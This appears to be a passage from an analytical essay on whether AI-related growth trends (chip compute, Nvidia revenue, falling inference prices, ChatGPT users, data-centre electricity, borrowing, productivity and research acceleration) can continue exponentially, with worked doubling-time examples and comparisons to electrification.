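Chip sales have grown less steadily. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since then it has risen 2.5-fold a year. Extrapolating the 2023 rate for two more years would have given 36-fold growth, but the actual figure was about 6-fold.

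By contrast, Nvidia's revenue would have led forecasters to predict too little growth. In the quarter that ends in October, it grew 206% in 2023, 94% in 2024 and 62% in 2025, which looks like the upper half of an S-curve. In 2026 it grew 103%, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Data centres accounted for 93% of that revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, which would be a quarterly rise of 12%, down from 20%. At 12% a quarter, revenue would take about 18 months to double.

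Nvidia's revenue rose about 1.8-fold a year over the two years to October 2026, while the computing power each dollar bought rose about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in computing power of about 2.7-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold for all AI chips.

Nvidia also keeps about $75 of every $100 in revenue after paying to produce its chips. Competitors could force it to charge less, and its revenue could then fall even as AI companies bought more computing power. Similarly, makers of Lisp machines lost their market in the 1980s while computers as a whole kept improving.

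### How quickly prices fall

Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score over time on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. It fell 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems but only 7-fold to 10-fold on games.

Roodman and Bye's most striking example is far from typical. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for four hundredths of a cent a question. They calculate that the price fell 725-fold, compared with about 45-fold at their average rate of decline.

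The price also falls more slowly as time passes since AI first reached the score. At first it falls 75-fold a year, halving about every two months. Two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year, halving in more than five months. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

The average rate of decline therefore stays high partly because developers keep reaching new scores, and the price of achieving each new score then falls quickly. If a company already uses AI for a routine task, the cost of that task is unlikely to keep falling 13-fold a year.

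A company's total AI bill may even rise. CTV News reports that AI agents have sharply raised businesses' costs because they use far more computing power than a chatbot answering a question. Many companies have switched to less capable models in response, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in the summer of 2026.

In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may come from a subsidy that will end. Another commenter notes that a finished piece of work also requires repeated attempts, checks and a person to approve it, and expects the cost of all this to fall much more slowly.

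### OpenAI's users: a worked example

A doubling time can be calculated from any two measurements by dividing the time between them by the number of doublings:

T = t / log2(N2/N1)

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in early November 2023 to 800 million in early October 2025. That is three doublings in 23 months, or an average of 7.7 months each.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion users, 1.5 times as many as just under 12 months earlier. That growth rate implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

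The true slowdown for ChatGPT was probably greater, because the 800 million were users of ChatGPT, while OpenAI described the 1.2 billion as its "collective" total. When the company announced its first billion users earlier in 2026, CTV News noted that the count included users of other products, such as the programming tool Codex.

The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) provides a fairer comparison. It reported in July that ChatGPT itself was about to reach 1 billion weekly users. Growth from 800 million to 1 billion in nine or ten months gives a doubling time of about 30 months.

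OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025. If the number had kept doubling at its earlier rate after October, it would have reached just over a billion by the end of December, so the target closely matched the trend. OpenAI had better data on its users than anyone else, but growth still fell short of what it expected.

Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users slowed with little warning. In August 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said their number had quadrupled in a year (Willison, 2025), equivalent to a doubling every six months. Within half a year, the doubling time had risen to more than two years.

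Growth has also slowed in absolute terms. ChatGPT added 400 million weekly users in the eight months to October 2025. OpenAI then took almost 12 months to add the next 400 million, even though the later count included more products. This pattern is consistent with an S-curve past its inflection point. Some slowdown was unavoidable, because at the earlier percentage rate of growth ChatGPT's weekly users would have outnumbered the roughly 6 billion people online by August 2027.

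Part of the slowdown may come from people choosing Google's Gemini or Chinese models, in which case total AI use is growing faster than OpenAI's figures suggest. User counts also don't measure how much each person uses AI, so they can level off while the amount of work people give to AI keeps rising quickly. Someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

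### Electricity: a second worked example

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the IEA projected that they would use 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The yearly growth rate is:

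(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.156, or about 16%

At that rate, electricity use doubles every 4.8 years, while the computing power of new AI chips has been doubling every nine months. The rates differ partly because each generation of chips does more calculations with the same electricity, and partly because the total includes data centres for email, video and ordinary business software, which grow more slowly. The IEA expects AI facilities to account for about three-quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours.

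This row of the table is a projection, and others expect much faster growth. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours. Even at 60% of full power, those data centres would use about 960 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as the IEA expects for all data centres worldwide in 2030.

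Both figures could be right only if construction sped up enormously after 2030 or many of the buildings stood partly idle. The IEA says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, so companies will not build all of them. That is a reason to doubt the higher figure, but the agency has been too cautious before, as its old scenario for solar power shows.

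### What could slow the growth in computing power

The IEA identifies several physical limits. Data centres are waiting for grid connections, and manufacturers cannot supply enough power equipment, memory chips or chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI has raised component prices and that consumer electronics are becoming more expensive as a result.

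Construction also takes time. Epoch AI finds that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would double about every 11 months, half as fast as the computing power used for training.

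Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that they have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

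The world's supply of chips is another limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than chip production because other companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI expects the top developers to take a much larger share within a few years, after which they could grow only about as fast as production does.

Money may eventually be the most important limit. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on American data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. If it doubled every year, it would reach 20% of GDP in three years. Once spending stops growing, computing power can grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. The table shows how much these limits would change the result.

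| What happens | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute keeps its trend since 2020 | 5-fold | 625-fold |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | About 160-fold |
| Developers grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 39-fold |
| Spending on chips stops growing | 1.5-fold | 5-fold |

All four rows show exponential growth, and a futurist could call any of them a success for the hard trend. But a developer whose plans depended on 625-fold growth would be in serious trouble if growth followed the bottom row.

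Epoch AI says current trends in training "appear set to continue through 2030". In 2024 it estimated that training runs could reach about 2 × 10^29 calculations by then. The largest run it has identified, for the Grok 4 model that xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. A run of the projected size would be 400 times larger. Training runs would reach that size in early 2029 if they grew 5-fold a year, or in early 2032 if they grew 2.5-fold. The projection therefore allows several more years of fast growth, but it does not support the idea that growth will continue indefinitely.

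### Borrowing to build

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for data centres with the cash their businesses brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects this spending to pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

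The companies are making up the difference with bonds, leases, joint ventures and loans from private lenders. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the customer fails, the chipmaker loses its investment and its sales to that customer.

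Debt makes the growth rate matter more, as it did for the telecoms companies that borrowed to lay fibre in the 1990s. Lenders to AI companies are in one respect worse off, because fibre remains useful for decades, while about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is IT equipment, which can lose value sooner. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 21 months, a chip bought today will compete in three and a half years with chips that offer four times the computing power for the same price.

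They are safer in another respect, because most of the spending comes from companies with large profits from other businesses. But Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending.

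If such a boom is slow to arrive, lenders may demand higher interest or stop lending. Computing power would then grow more slowly even if the technology were improving as fast as ever.

### Effects on output

Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the boom has added to GDP. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

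Imports account for most of the difference. When an American company buys $1 billion of foreign servers, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so GDP does not change. Furman assumes that imports make up three-quarters of companies' spending on equipment and construction.

Rising share prices have also made Americans wealthier and more willing to spend. Together, the data centres and the stock market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, with no recession. He stresses that this result comes from a single model.

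These gains come from building AI and from investors' enthusiasm for it. They would have been much the same if the data centres had mined cryptocurrency instead. Furman treats the gains from *using* AI separately and calls the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to profit from earlier investment. He explains this with a "J-curve", in which companies adopting a major technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which lowers their measured productivity, and benefit later.

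The J-curve is plausible, but like Gartner's hype cycle, it can explain opposite results. If productivity growth is low, companies are still investing, and if it is high, the investment has paid off. A single year of high growth is also weak evidence, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. ITIF expects AI's effects over the next decade to be modest.

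Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Barr (2026) notes in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the United States created almost no jobs in 2025, but that its labour force hardly grew either. Weak hiring could therefore come from a shortage of new workers as well as from AI.

AI adoption, as measured in business surveys, has grown much faster than output, but it cannot do so for long. The Census Bureau estimated that almost 10% of American companies were using AI in August 2025. Three more doublings would bring that share to about 80%, and a fourth would take it past 100%. McKinsey's broader measure had already reached about 80% in 2025.

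Even a controlled experiment may not settle how much AI helps, because it becomes harder to find people willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful. METR (2026) had software developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. Among newly recruited developers, AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 4%, with a range of 15% less time to 9% more. METR thinks the real benefit could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were less likely to be in the experiment.

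### Have discoveries sped up?

AI may raise output more in the long run if it speeds up research. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected public records of discoveries and checked whether their pace changed around January 2026. The clearest change was in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
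|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The records for OpenSSL and cURL link many of the extra reports to AI. Only about 1% of Microsoft's reports mention AI, although researchers do not always disclose the tools they use. Some of the rise may also come from companies spending more to look for flaws.

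Most people care more about how many flaws attackers use than how many are reported. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose 45%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so this gap may change.

In mathematics, METR found "some" acceleration but thought it hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 papers in combinatorics in July 2026, almost twice as many as in January, but this count doesn't measure the papers' quality. Results on famous open problems later that year removed most of the doubt that mathematics had sped up.

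METR saw no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress across seven measures of efficiency, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the time needed to train a small language model. Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and the 2025 version of Gurobi, a program for solving planning problems, was only 0.6% faster than the previous one.

One of the seven changed completely within three months. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. From 1990 to 2024 researchers lowered the best known value by 0.004, to about 2.371. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25.

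This was about 30 times as much progress as in the previous 34 years, and the proof also rules out any lower value, so no further improvement is possible. The series was almost flat until it reached this limit, and it never grew exponentially. The practical benefit may be small, since methods of this kind often save work only on tables far larger than anyone uses.

METR suggests that the fields differ partly because some problems may suit AI better and because companies spend more on some than on others. AI developers also have good reason to keep better training methods secret, so public records could fail to show an acceleration in the field that matters most for AI's own growth.

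### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity did?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Better models speed up invention, but organisations still need time to train staff, set up new procedures and get legal approval. These steps take longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

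In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. AI therefore looks far more important to the economy when measured by users than by hours.

History also supports them. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) uses the farm tractor and the dynamo, an electric generator, as precedents. Older factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electricity allowed a better layout, with a motor for each machine, but owners had to redesign the factory to benefit. In a 1990 study that Rinehart cites, the economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

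The argument for faster change is that AI may be able to do some of the reorganising itself, whereas people had to redesign factories to use electricity. An AI agent can use the same software, documents and email as the person it helps, so a company may not need to rebuild much. New agents also don't need years of schooling. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running, but this is an upper limit and assumes they use cheap models.

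AI companies provide the best evidence for this view. Anthropic says its staff add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, but not eight times, because the extra code is worth less than the code they would have written anyway. If AI also speeds up the research that improves AI, later models could overcome obstacles that limit today's.

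This evidence comes from an unusually favourable setting. An AI company builds the tool, employs the people who use it, and can reorganise their work without asking a regulator, all of which is harder for a hospital. Even so, not all AI companies report faster progress. Google DeepMind's pace was steady up to October 2026.

So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore been more accurate about the economy as a whole, but the case for rapid change is stronger in programming, mathematics and security research. In those fields, one person can start using AI without waiting for an organisation to change and can often check the results with a computer. It is much less certain how many other jobs AI could transform in the same way.

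Productivity figures could eventually settle the dispute. American output per hour grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, when companies were adopting computers and many other new technologies. A return to that rate would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, but several years of growth at 5% or more would be very hard to reconcile with it.
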